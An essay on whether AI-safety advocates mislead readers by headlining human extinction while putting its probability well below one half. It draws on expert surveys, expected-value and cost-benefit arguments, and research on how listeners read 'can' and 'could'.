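# Emphasising AI Extinction While Thinking It Unlikely

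## What advocates believe and what they put first

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often put human extinction first. In May 2023 many of the best-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (quoted in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long worried about superhuman AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026 a series of similar warnings from inside the AI companies reached millions of people who had never followed the subject. Yet many of those who give these warnings put the probability of extinction well below one half.

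Whether that is wrong depends on whether it misleads people, which is different from lying to them. Misleading people means causing them to believe something false without stating a falsehood, and true but selective statements often do this.

Suppose Ruth, who works on AI safety, says when pressed for a number that there is a 10% chance AI will kill everyone. She publishes an article headlined "AI could kill everyone on Earth". It opens with how that might happen, spends most of its length on it, and never mentions the 10% figure. Nothing in the article is false by her own estimate, since a 10% chance means that AI could kill everyone. But she also thinks it nine times as likely that AI won't, and her readers can't learn this from the article.

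Whether Ruth misleads readers depends partly on how they reason and partly on what she was trying to do. It also matters how many real advocates resemble her, and many don't.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and p(doom)

A credence is how likely a person thinks something is, expressed as a percentage. Ruth's credence in extinction is 10%. That is a moderate credence, meaning one from roughly 1% to just below 50%. She doesn't expect extinction, but she thinks it is too likely to ignore. Her article emphasises extinction by putting it in the headline and the opening and giving it most of the space.

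Extinction means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity, as when AI systems take control for good but leave people alive. Someone can therefore think an existential catastrophe much more likely than extinction. Suppose Ruth gives a 40% chance to AI systems taking permanent control, and thinks everybody dies in a quarter of those cases. She then puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 40% and the chance of extinction at 10% (0.4 × 0.25), and could honestly give either number, depending on the question.

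Predicting mass death is different from predicting extinction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government.

People in the field use one informal name, p(doom), for credences in any of these events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that the definition of "doom" varies between existential catastrophe, extinction and permanent disempowerment. Examples of confusing them are easy to find. The main text of *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces Wikipedia's list of p(doom) figures as estimates of human extinction, but the footnote gives Wikipedia's own broader definition, "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Aaron Scher of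 MIRI made a similar mistake on television, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), when he put the median view among surveyed AI researchers at "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The researchers had answered a question about extinction *or* severe disempowerment.

### What the surveys found

The closest thing to a poll of advocates is a February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead work on catastrophic risks. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people let them publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

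Most of these people, then, do not expect extinction or disempowerment. The question covered both outcomes, so their credences in extinction alone must be the same or lower. One respondent put extinction below 10% but gave disempowerment a significant chance, and another thought full extinction "fairly hard". Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future without present-day humans if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

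The sample is limited because the organisers invited mostly people who had already concluded that these risks were worth devoting their careers to, and the published answers come only from those who consented. One critic complained that the guest list leaned heavily towards one cluster of opinion, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. Such selection can change the results a lot. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees at a Harvard University event gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before it began.

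AI researchers at large give lower numbers, but moderate estimates are common among them as well as among campaigners. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. It emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press. Researchers gave a median probability of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, to AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of what appears to be the same survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, which puts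 around half of the researchers who answered between 1% and 25%.

Only about one researcher in ten replied, so frightened researchers may have been more likely to answer. To guard against this, AI Impacts obscures the topic in the invitation, pays respondents and sends many reminders, according to its *FAQ*. Portfolio also reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. The answers were already more than 18 months old when they were published.

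The 2023 round has been superseded but still circulates. Its median answer to the same question was 5% and its mean was 16.2%. By the next round the median had doubled, while the mean had risen by two points. The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because people answer in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. Another 2023 result helps explain Ruth's position, since it shows that a person can be hopeful about AI on balance and still give disaster a probability she would find intolerable anywhere else. In that round, 68% of respondents thought machines that outdo humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

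Forecasters who answer a more exact question tend to give lower probabilities. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in prediction contests, several questions. One was about the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For 2030 the figures are 0.08% and 1%. Extinction within five years is only the most extreme case of such a catastrophe, so these experts' credences in it should be lower still. The comparison with AI Impacts is loose, because a world in which AI rules over a living but powerless humanity would not count as a catastrophe under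 the Institute's definition.

The institute asked about extinction alone in an earlier tournament, in 2022. The median AI expert gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. These estimates predate ChatGPT and may well have changed since, but they suggest how much of a typical "10%" comes from other outcomes that people include in the question.

### The numbers that go with famous names

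Journalists usually illustrate this with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI; Elon Musk, who owns an AI company; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists them together. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Musk has put "the risk" as high as 20%. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

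Only Hinton's figure is clearly about extinction. Axios doesn't specify which event Musk meant, and Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes far short of everyone dying. The three figures may not be odds on the same event, so Amodei's higher number doesn't necessarily make him the most pessimistic.

The estimates attributed to Hinton also vary. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The 10% to 20% in Axios has no deadline. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives his estimate as 50%. He may have changed his mind, answered different questions, or both.

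Current and former researchers at AI companies have also given estimates, and their conditions vary just as much. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a statement by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, that puts it at about 50% and gives no time limit. In the same work, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates the technology or coordinates a slowdown, so quoting his figure without that condition may misrepresent his view.

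### Who expects what

Some advocates are close to certain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yudkowsky above 95%. Soares told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that literally everyone dying is "the most likely outcome". The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book accurately conveys that they expect superhuman AI to kill everybody if anyone builds it by present methods. Plenty of their colleagues think these advocates are badly wrong, but the emphasis they put on extinction matches how likely they believe it is.

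At the other end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at under 0.01%. TVW reports that he thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will come to mediate all the information people receive. Field's survey of 111 AI experts may help explain why the two ends are so far apart. Answers tended to cluster around one of two views, AI as a tool that people control or AI as an agent that they can't, and those who saw a tool also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risk. But some respondents held a mix of views, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, which means at least a fifth agreed with both.

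The question about Ruth applies to the people in between, such as Nanda and Yoshua Bengio. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Bengio, another founder of modern AI, at 20%. Irving, at about 50%, is on the border. In November 2026, Mother Jones described the wider AI safety community similarly, as far more alarmed than it had been but not treating extreme outcomes as inevitable.

People with moderate credences have a real choice about what to put first, and they don't all choose extinction. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. They warned of progress running "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and the statement itself never mentions extinction. Other researchers simply worry more about something else.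 Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, but the largest share, 37.9%, named malicious use by humans as the main danger of the next ten years, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports. The sample is small. A team at University College London that asked over 4,000 researchers about their worries also found "a very different story" from the headlines about doom, writes Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

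Advocates who talk about extinction in public often aren't hiding a private belief that it is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it unlikely. Hinton gave his estimate to the BBC, and Nanda and Irving gave theirs in video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research put online, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. "Unlikely" is also an odd word for a probability that the speaker finds ridiculously high. Some people may even be more alarmed in private than in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleges that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press while people at the companies express fear in private. This is only one man's account, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that public alarm is exaggerated.

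Ruth's case still holds in a narrower form. She may have stated her credence in an interview or a reply on social media, but it isn't in the article, and most people who see her headline will never look for it.

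## Why an unlikely catastrophe can deserve the most attention

Ruth can defend her article without claiming that extinction is likely. People often take precautions against things they don't expect to happen. Homeowners insure against fires that most of them will never have, and few people would board a plane with a one in a thousand chance of crashing. A 10% chance of extinction is a hundred times higher, and extinction would kill everyone rather than one plane's passengers. So Ruth might say that extinction deserves the headline even though she doesn't expect it.

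This expected-value argument is good up to a point. Its strength depends less on the size of the risk than on what anyone can do about it.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from an outcome is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so Ruth's 10% chance of extinction gives:

expected loss = 10% × 8.2 billion = 820 million deaths

The figure of 820 million deaths is an expected loss, which lets her compare dangers of different sizes, and not a forecast. Suppose she also thinks there is a 90% chance that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals will kill 100,000 people. The expected loss from those attacks is 90,000 deaths, about nine thousand times smaller than the expected loss from extinction, even though she expects the attacks and doesn't expect extinction.

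A large expected loss still isn't a reason to do anything. If an asteroid were on its way and nobody could deflect it, the expected loss would be enormous and money spent on deflection would be wasted. What matters for action is how far an effort lowers the probability:

lives saved in expectation = fall in probability × number of people who would otherwise die

Suppose a research programme would cut the risk of extinction by one hundredth of its current level. Ruth puts the risk at 10%, so by her estimate it would fall to 9.9%, which in a population of 8.2 billion saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. For a colleague who puts the risk at 1%, it would fall to 0.99%, saving 820,000 lives in expectation, a tenth as many. Even that is about nine times the number Ruth could save by preventing the hospital attacks altogether.

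The colleague might also expect the programme to work better than Ruth expects it to. If he thinks it would remove a tenth of his 1% risk, the risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points, saving the same 8.2 million lives in expectation. So how likely a person thinks extinction is doesn't settle how much they should want to do about it.

### Counting only people now alive

The argument need not rely on caring about people who don't exist yet. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates what a purely selfish society would pay. US government agencies value an average American life at around $10 million when they decide which safety rules are worth the cost. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). That sum reflects the value of a whole remaining lifetime, so if the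 danger is a decade or two away, spreading it over those years comes to perhaps 5% to 10% of income a year.

That figure is for eliminating the risk completely, which nobody can offer, so Jones adjusts it for how much spending would reduce the risk. In his central case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

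He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low and the method of reducing it was poor.

Jones tests whether society should spend anything on reducing the risk by multiplying three numbers. The first is what people would pay to get rid of the removable risk, which in his central case is 60% of a year's GDP. The second is the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (a half), and the third is the number of years available (ten). If the result is below 1, the money does more good elsewhere. The central case gives 3. A starting risk of 0.1% gives 0.3, and a method one fifth as effective gives 0.6, so in either case society should spend nothing.

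Nobody has measured how effective spending on AI safety is, so Jones lets it range from useless to nearly perfect in his model. He told Gilson (2026), for an article from Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is. In his model, a 1% risk is large enough to justify enormous spending if the spending works. The same way of valuing lives can also favour building AI. Jones found in an earlier paper that people might reasonably accept fairly large extinction risks if AI reduces deaths from other causes.

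Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using a more ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They consider disasters from nuclear war, pandemics or AI that kill at least 5 billion people, and propose a package of American precautions costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that the package would lower the probability of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would kill at least five people in nine, so the package reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.

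They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, which gives a total benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything up front and the benefit arrives only after ten years, so they discount the benefit at 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, well above the cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a fall of 0.5 points, they put the benefits at over 20 times the cost.

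The argument depends on the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence. They claim the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. That seems a modest claim, but it is about the whole package, of which they allot at most $10 billion to AI. Most of the money would go to preparing for pandemics, where people have a much better idea of what to buy. Their analysis therefore makes a stronger case for preparing against catastrophes in general than for AI safety in particular.

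### Counting people who might live later

Some advocates also count everyone who would never be born. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. In what he called a conservative scenario, a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) future lives. Lowering the risk by one-millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would then be worth a hundred million lives.

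The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, with AI the largest part of it at 10%. He reached the 10% by estimating a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive in that time and a 20% chance that it would end in existential catastrophe if it did. Ord's credence is moderate, but he thinks the risk should be among humanity's top priorities, in large part because of the size of the future.

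Many people reject the premise that failing to create future people is a loss on this scale. Shulman and Thornley add that the argument "overshoots". If 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from the living for minuscule reductions in risk, for instance by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. No democracy would keep such a policy, so they advise people who care about the distant future to ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports.

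David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the premise for the sake of argument and attacks the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. A dangerous future is a short one, and so it is worth less. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and everything after it is *v*/*r*, which is five centuries' worth at a 20% risk and a hundred at 1%. Now suppose an effort cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of getting through rises by *f* × *r*, and the gain is:

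*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. This is awkward for anyone who argues both that the danger is high and that the long future makes reducing it overwhelmingly important, because people who survive AI this century still have to survive the dangers of every later one.

One solution is to suppose that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth about a tenth of one century. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will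 almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left. Thorstad doubts that the danger to humanity is temporary in this way. But he sets aside an argument that many AI safety advocates would put first, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by helping to manage every other risk.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, has a separate objection to Bostrom's hundred million lives. He points out that Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of lasting that long, the risk in *each* century would have to be no more than about two in a million. Writers who worry about existential risk often put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. This seemingly negligible improvement would therefore require making every century roughly a hundred thousand times safer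 than they think this one is. Nobody alive has much control over the risks a million years from now.

I find it hard to see how the figure of a hundred million survives this, but the case for

 reducing the risk doesn't depend on it. Even in Thorstad's simplest model, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth is worth a year of life for the whole of humanity, which looks small only next to 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

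### Why the tail can dominate the sum

The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in 2009. He showed that improbable extremes of warming can greatly affect the total in a cost-benefit analysis if probability falls more slowly than damage rises. Analysts had mostly concentrated on the middle of the range, assuming the extremes were too improbable to matter much.

If each disaster in a series is ten times as bad as the one before but a hundred times less likely, its expected loss is a tenth of the previous one's, and an analyst can safely ignore all but the first few. If each is only five times less likely, its expected loss is double the previous one's, and the worst disasters account for nearly all of the total. Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed. Weitzman argued that limited data make the tail fatter, because they can't rule out that the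 climate is far more sensitive than it seems. In his model, the amount society should sacrifice to avoid catastrophe had no upper limit unless he capped the possible damage. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions.

If only living people count, extinction can kill at most 8.2 billion. The expected loss is then finite, but the tail can still make up most of it. At Ruth's 10%, extinction is hardly a tail outcome. Weitzman's point is more useful to someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and may be tempted to round it down to zero, even though the expected loss is still 8.2 million deaths.

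### How advocates use the argument

In *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022), Neel Nanda argued for introducing newcomers to existential risk by starting with its probability. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who often started with the philosophy of future generations. Nanda thought this philosophy was a distraction, since he is sceptical of much of it and works on AI safety anyway. He suggested opening with the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance.

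Nanda used 1% as a threshold because he thought it was enough to justify the work. His own estimate for AI was probably 10% to 20%, "with high uncertainty". He also conceded that people could reasonably object to putting large resources into preventing something that might never have happened anyway. Readers of his post therefore learn what he believes as well as what he thinks follows from it, which readers of Ruth's article don't.

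In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, at 2.6%, but still concluded that "the situation is very dire" and that the world should do far more about it. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, explains that he reached this figure by multiplying five estimates: a 90% chance that somebody builds superhuman AI agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they can then defeat humanity. Harms thinks this way of reasoning makes disasters look too improbable, but praises the blogger's conclusion.

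Bentham's Bulldog added that his readers are much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. Alarm is reasonable at 2.6%, but this comparison makes the danger to each reader sound more certain than his estimate supports. The 2.6% includes futures in which people lose control but stay alive, and he told Harms that he meant AI built at any time up to the very distant future, when his readers will be long dead.

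Other campaigners apply the argument to dates. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, usually lead with the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. One campaigner argued that they should instead lead with the date by which there is a 10% chance of AGI, which he put in 2026, because the world needs a treaty before the danger arrives. He reasoned that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of an alien landing this year, nobody would wait for the median date to prepare.

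This makes sense as a rule for setting deadlines. A town that needs two days to evacuate should plan around the earliest plausible arrival of a hurricane. It is riskier as a headline, because a reader who sees "AGI in 2026" will take 2026 as the expected date unless the 10% is right beside it. The 10% is also the chance of AGI, not of extinction. One critic put the chance of AGI that year and the chance of doom if it came at no more than 10% each, which makes the chance of both at most 1%. Another pointed out that the forecasts depended on a short list of tests, including an old video game and a school mathematics exam, and that a system could pass them without being dangerous.

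### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises him a huge reward tomorrow in return. The man is almost certain that the mugger is lying. But however unlikely he thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, even if they can't say what.

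Critics sometimes accuse AI safety advocates of using enormous stakes to justify acting on a tiny probability. If the chance of extinction is 10%, or even 1%, the accusation fails, because people sensibly wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks. The accusation is stronger against arguments about future generations. One critic of Bostrom imagines a choice between two buttons. The first saves a billion living people from certain death, and the second lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by an amount too small to notice. With enough future lives at stake, the calculation favours the second button, and many people would take that as proof that the calculation is wrong.

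The problem can also return when one person's effort barely changes the risk. Ruth's risk is 10%, but her article might lower it by only one in a billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, that would save about eight lives on average, which seems well worth an afternoon's writing. But she cannot tell such a small fall from no change or a slight rise. Advocates can reply that the same is true of voting, and that they should count the combined effect of thousands of people. This reply is fair, provided there is good reason to think that their combined efforts lower the risk.

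### Whether the effort works

One commenter on Nanda's post objected that a problem's importance isn't enough. There also has to be a good plan for lowering the 1% chance, and people in the field disagree about whether much of the research described as AI safety lowers it. Some think that careless efforts make things worse. Another commenter found it plausible that the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind had accepted several of the arguments about AI risk and then started companies that built the technology. If that is right, drawing attention to the danger has at least sometimes helped to bring it closer.

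Others estimated the cost of reducing the risk. One commenter supposed that $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and got $1,780 per life saved by counting seven generations. The figure is about $12,500 if we count only the 8 billion or so people then alive, compared with roughly $4,500 for a leading malaria programme. Another commenter thought the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, which brings the figure for people then alive below $1,250. Both accepted that the risk was serious, but for someone who cares only about the living, whether AI safety saves lives for less money than malaria prevention can depend on a single guess about cost.

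### Likelier harms

Extinction also competes for attention with disasters that would kill fewer people but are more likely. If a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is ten times as likely as extinction, the two have the same expected loss among people now alive, and only the value of future generations gives a reason to put extinction first. Nanda accepts that the case that something could kill almost everyone is much stronger than the case that it could kill literally everyone, including people in submarines and bunkers, and he doesn't much mind which of the two his work prevents. One commenter worried that emphasising the long term was prolonging the neglect of catastrophes that wouldn't end humanity, which he thought were far more likely.

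Sometimes one precaution works against several dangers, so they don't compete. Shulman and Thornley note that their package would also prevent smaller disasters, and that its pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they only prevented another Covid-19. A campaigner could then win support for the same policy by talking about the more likely harm.

Ruth needs to compare the value of one more article about extinction with that of one more article about something else. In 2022 a defender of Nanda's pitch described AI extinction risk as a problem that fewer than 500 people were working on. An extra article probably did more good then than after the warnings of September 2026, because heavy news coverage changes the value of another article but not the size of the expected loss.

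### Attention is not likelihood

None of these calculations makes extinction more likely than Ruth's estimate of 10%. If she has reason to think that public concern would lead to effective precautions, she has a good case for putting extinction in the headline and giving it most of the article, but these grounds don't justify leaving readers with the belief that it will probably happen. The claim that the stakes are high enough to excuse exaggeration is a separate moral one, and expected loss alone doesn't establish it.

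The argument works properly only if the audience knows roughly how likely the catastrophe is. In Jones's model, doubling the starting risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%. Voters who misjudge the risk by a factor of two would therefore support a budget that is wrong by trillions of dollars. They would also misjudge what to give up for safety, including any medical benefits of AI that a slowdown would delay. If Ruth wants her readers to weigh extinction as she does, they need to know her 10% estimate as well as her headline.

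## How listeners infer likelihood from emphasis

Ruth's readers don't know how likely she thinks extinction is, so they have to guess from what she wrote. They have the word "could", the headline, the order of her points, and a lot of detail about how everyone might die. They can reasonably treat all of this as evidence of what she believes, because people interpret one another this way all the time.

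### What a speaker implies

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful. A helpful speaker gives as much information as the listener needs, stays relevant, speaks clearly and doesn't say things she has no evidence for. An implicature is what a listener may reasonably take her to mean beyond her literal words, assuming she follows these rules. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say the garage is open, but mentioning it would be pointless if he thought it was closed, so the driver takes him to mean that it is open as far as the passer-by knows.

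A reader of "AI could kill everyone on Earth" can reason in the same way. Countless things could happen, so a helpful writer must have a reason to devote an article to this one, and an obvious reason is that she expects it. If she thought everyone would most likely survive, surely she would have said so, because readers would want to know.

But the rule about giving enough information also supports the opposite conclusion. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen discusses a scientist who predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees". Taken literally, this allows for ten degrees, but listeners expect something close to 1.5, because a scientist who expected far more would have given a higher minimum. Similarly, Ruth wrote "could" rather than "will" or "probably will". A writer who expected extinction would normally choose stronger wording, as Yudkowsky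 and Soares did in the title of their book.

An attentive reader therefore has one clue that Ruth's credence is high and another that it isn't. Prominence also doesn't always suggest likelihood. When cabin crew explain the life jackets at the start of a flight, passengers don't conclude that the plane will come down in the sea, because they know the crew would do this whatever the odds. A reader who sees Ruth's article as a safety briefing will infer much less from the headline than one who sees it as a forecast.

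Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. Ruth could write, "AI could kill everyone on Earth, though I think there's a nine in ten chance that it won't." That sentence is alarming but consistent, so her headline didn't commit her to thinking extinction likely. But the headline leaves out the second half, so readers have to infer how likely she thinks extinction is.

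### "Can" and "could"

*Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) describes five experiments on how people use and understand the words "can" and "will". In four of them, participants saw how much some feature of a product varied and wrote natural sentences about it using one of the two words. For laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, they wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They used the words the same way for good and bad events. In the fifth experiment, which tested how people understand the words, participants took even statements with "can" to imply that the outcome was probable.

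In the extremity effect, speakers use "can" for the most extreme outcome, which is usually rare, but listeners think that outcome is fairly likely. According to Teigen's review, people choose 3.5 hours as the "possible" battery life even when only 5% to 10% of the batteries last that long.

Teigen (2025) described a classroom example in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture to fellow researchers. He told students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000, and asked them to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win …". Most (80%) wrote $1,000. He then gave them "In this lottery, it is almost impossible to win …", and they smiled and wrote $1,000 again.

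The effect also appears with climate change, a subject people care about more than batteries. In *It can become 5 °C warmer*, Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018) ran five experiments in which participants saw graphs and written projections of global warming, sea level rise and other effects of climate change. Participants used "can" for the highest values shown, however improbable, yet believed an outcome that "can" happen had a substantial chance of happening. The result held in Norwegian and English, and also for "could", "may" and "possible".

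Juanchich and Sirota, in *How much will the sea level rise?*, measured the size of the mismatch. They showed Americans recruited online a chart of projected sea level rises by 2100, ranging from 10 to 18 inches. The middle values were common, and the two ends each appeared in 10% of the projections. Participants filled in the number in a sentence such as "It is possible that the sea will rise … inches", and then gave the chances of that rise happening. A separate group of around 90 to 100 people completed the task for each of three probability terms, and about a third of each group saw the term without any numbers attached. These are the results for that third:

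| Term | Share who chose a rise at or beyond the ends of the range | How often the chosen rise appeared in the projections (average) | Probability participants gave it (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 90% | 5% | 25% |
| "possible" | 47% | 25% | 58% |
| "virtually certain" | 20% | 32% | 67% |

Participants who had just read the chart thought the rise they chose as "possible" was more than twice as likely as the chart implied. But the same people chose the rise and estimated its probability, so the experiment didn't test how someone else would interpret the sentence.

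The overestimate may also be smaller than it looks. If the sea rises 16 inches, it has also risen 14, so someone who says that a 14-inch rise is possible may mean at least 14. On that reading, the "possible" rises occurred in about 50% of the projections on average, not far from the 58% that participants gave. Juanchich and Sirota doubt that most people were thinking this way, since only 39% of those in the "possible" experiment, across all its versions, gave a probability closer to the "at least" figure than to the exact one. The "at least" reading also doesn't reduce the overestimate at the very top of the range, because no projection exceeded 18 inches. The same applies to extinction, because no higher death toll is possible.

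Juanchich and Sirota expected people with stronger beliefs about climate change to choose more extreme rises, but found no sign of this. Using "could" for the worst case therefore seems to be ordinary English, and readers shouldn't take Ruth's use of it as evidence of an agenda. In the "possible" experiment, however, stronger believers overestimated the probabilities by more (a correlation of 0.39). Someone who already worries about AI may likewise infer a higher probability from "could" than someone who doesn't.

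Most people talk about danger the way Ruth does. Teigen and two colleagues asked people why activities such as mountain climbing and drinking are risky. People always mentioned how bad the outcome might be, but mentioned its probability in fewer than 10% to 15% of cases. Instead they used "can", as in "you can fall and be killed", without meaning that most climbers die.

These experiments were not about AI, and they differ from Ruth's case in at least two ways. Participants had a chart or a list of figures in front of them. Ruth's readers have nothing like that to check her against, so they should depend more on her wording. But many people start out thinking that extinction by AI is absurd, and a stranger saying it "could" happen may not move them much, whereas nobody has strong opinions about how long an unfamiliar laptop battery lasts. The experiments also tested only single sentences.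 There is good evidence that people overestimate how likely something is when told it "could" happen, but these experiments don't show whether a headline and 2,000 words on the subject raise the estimate further.

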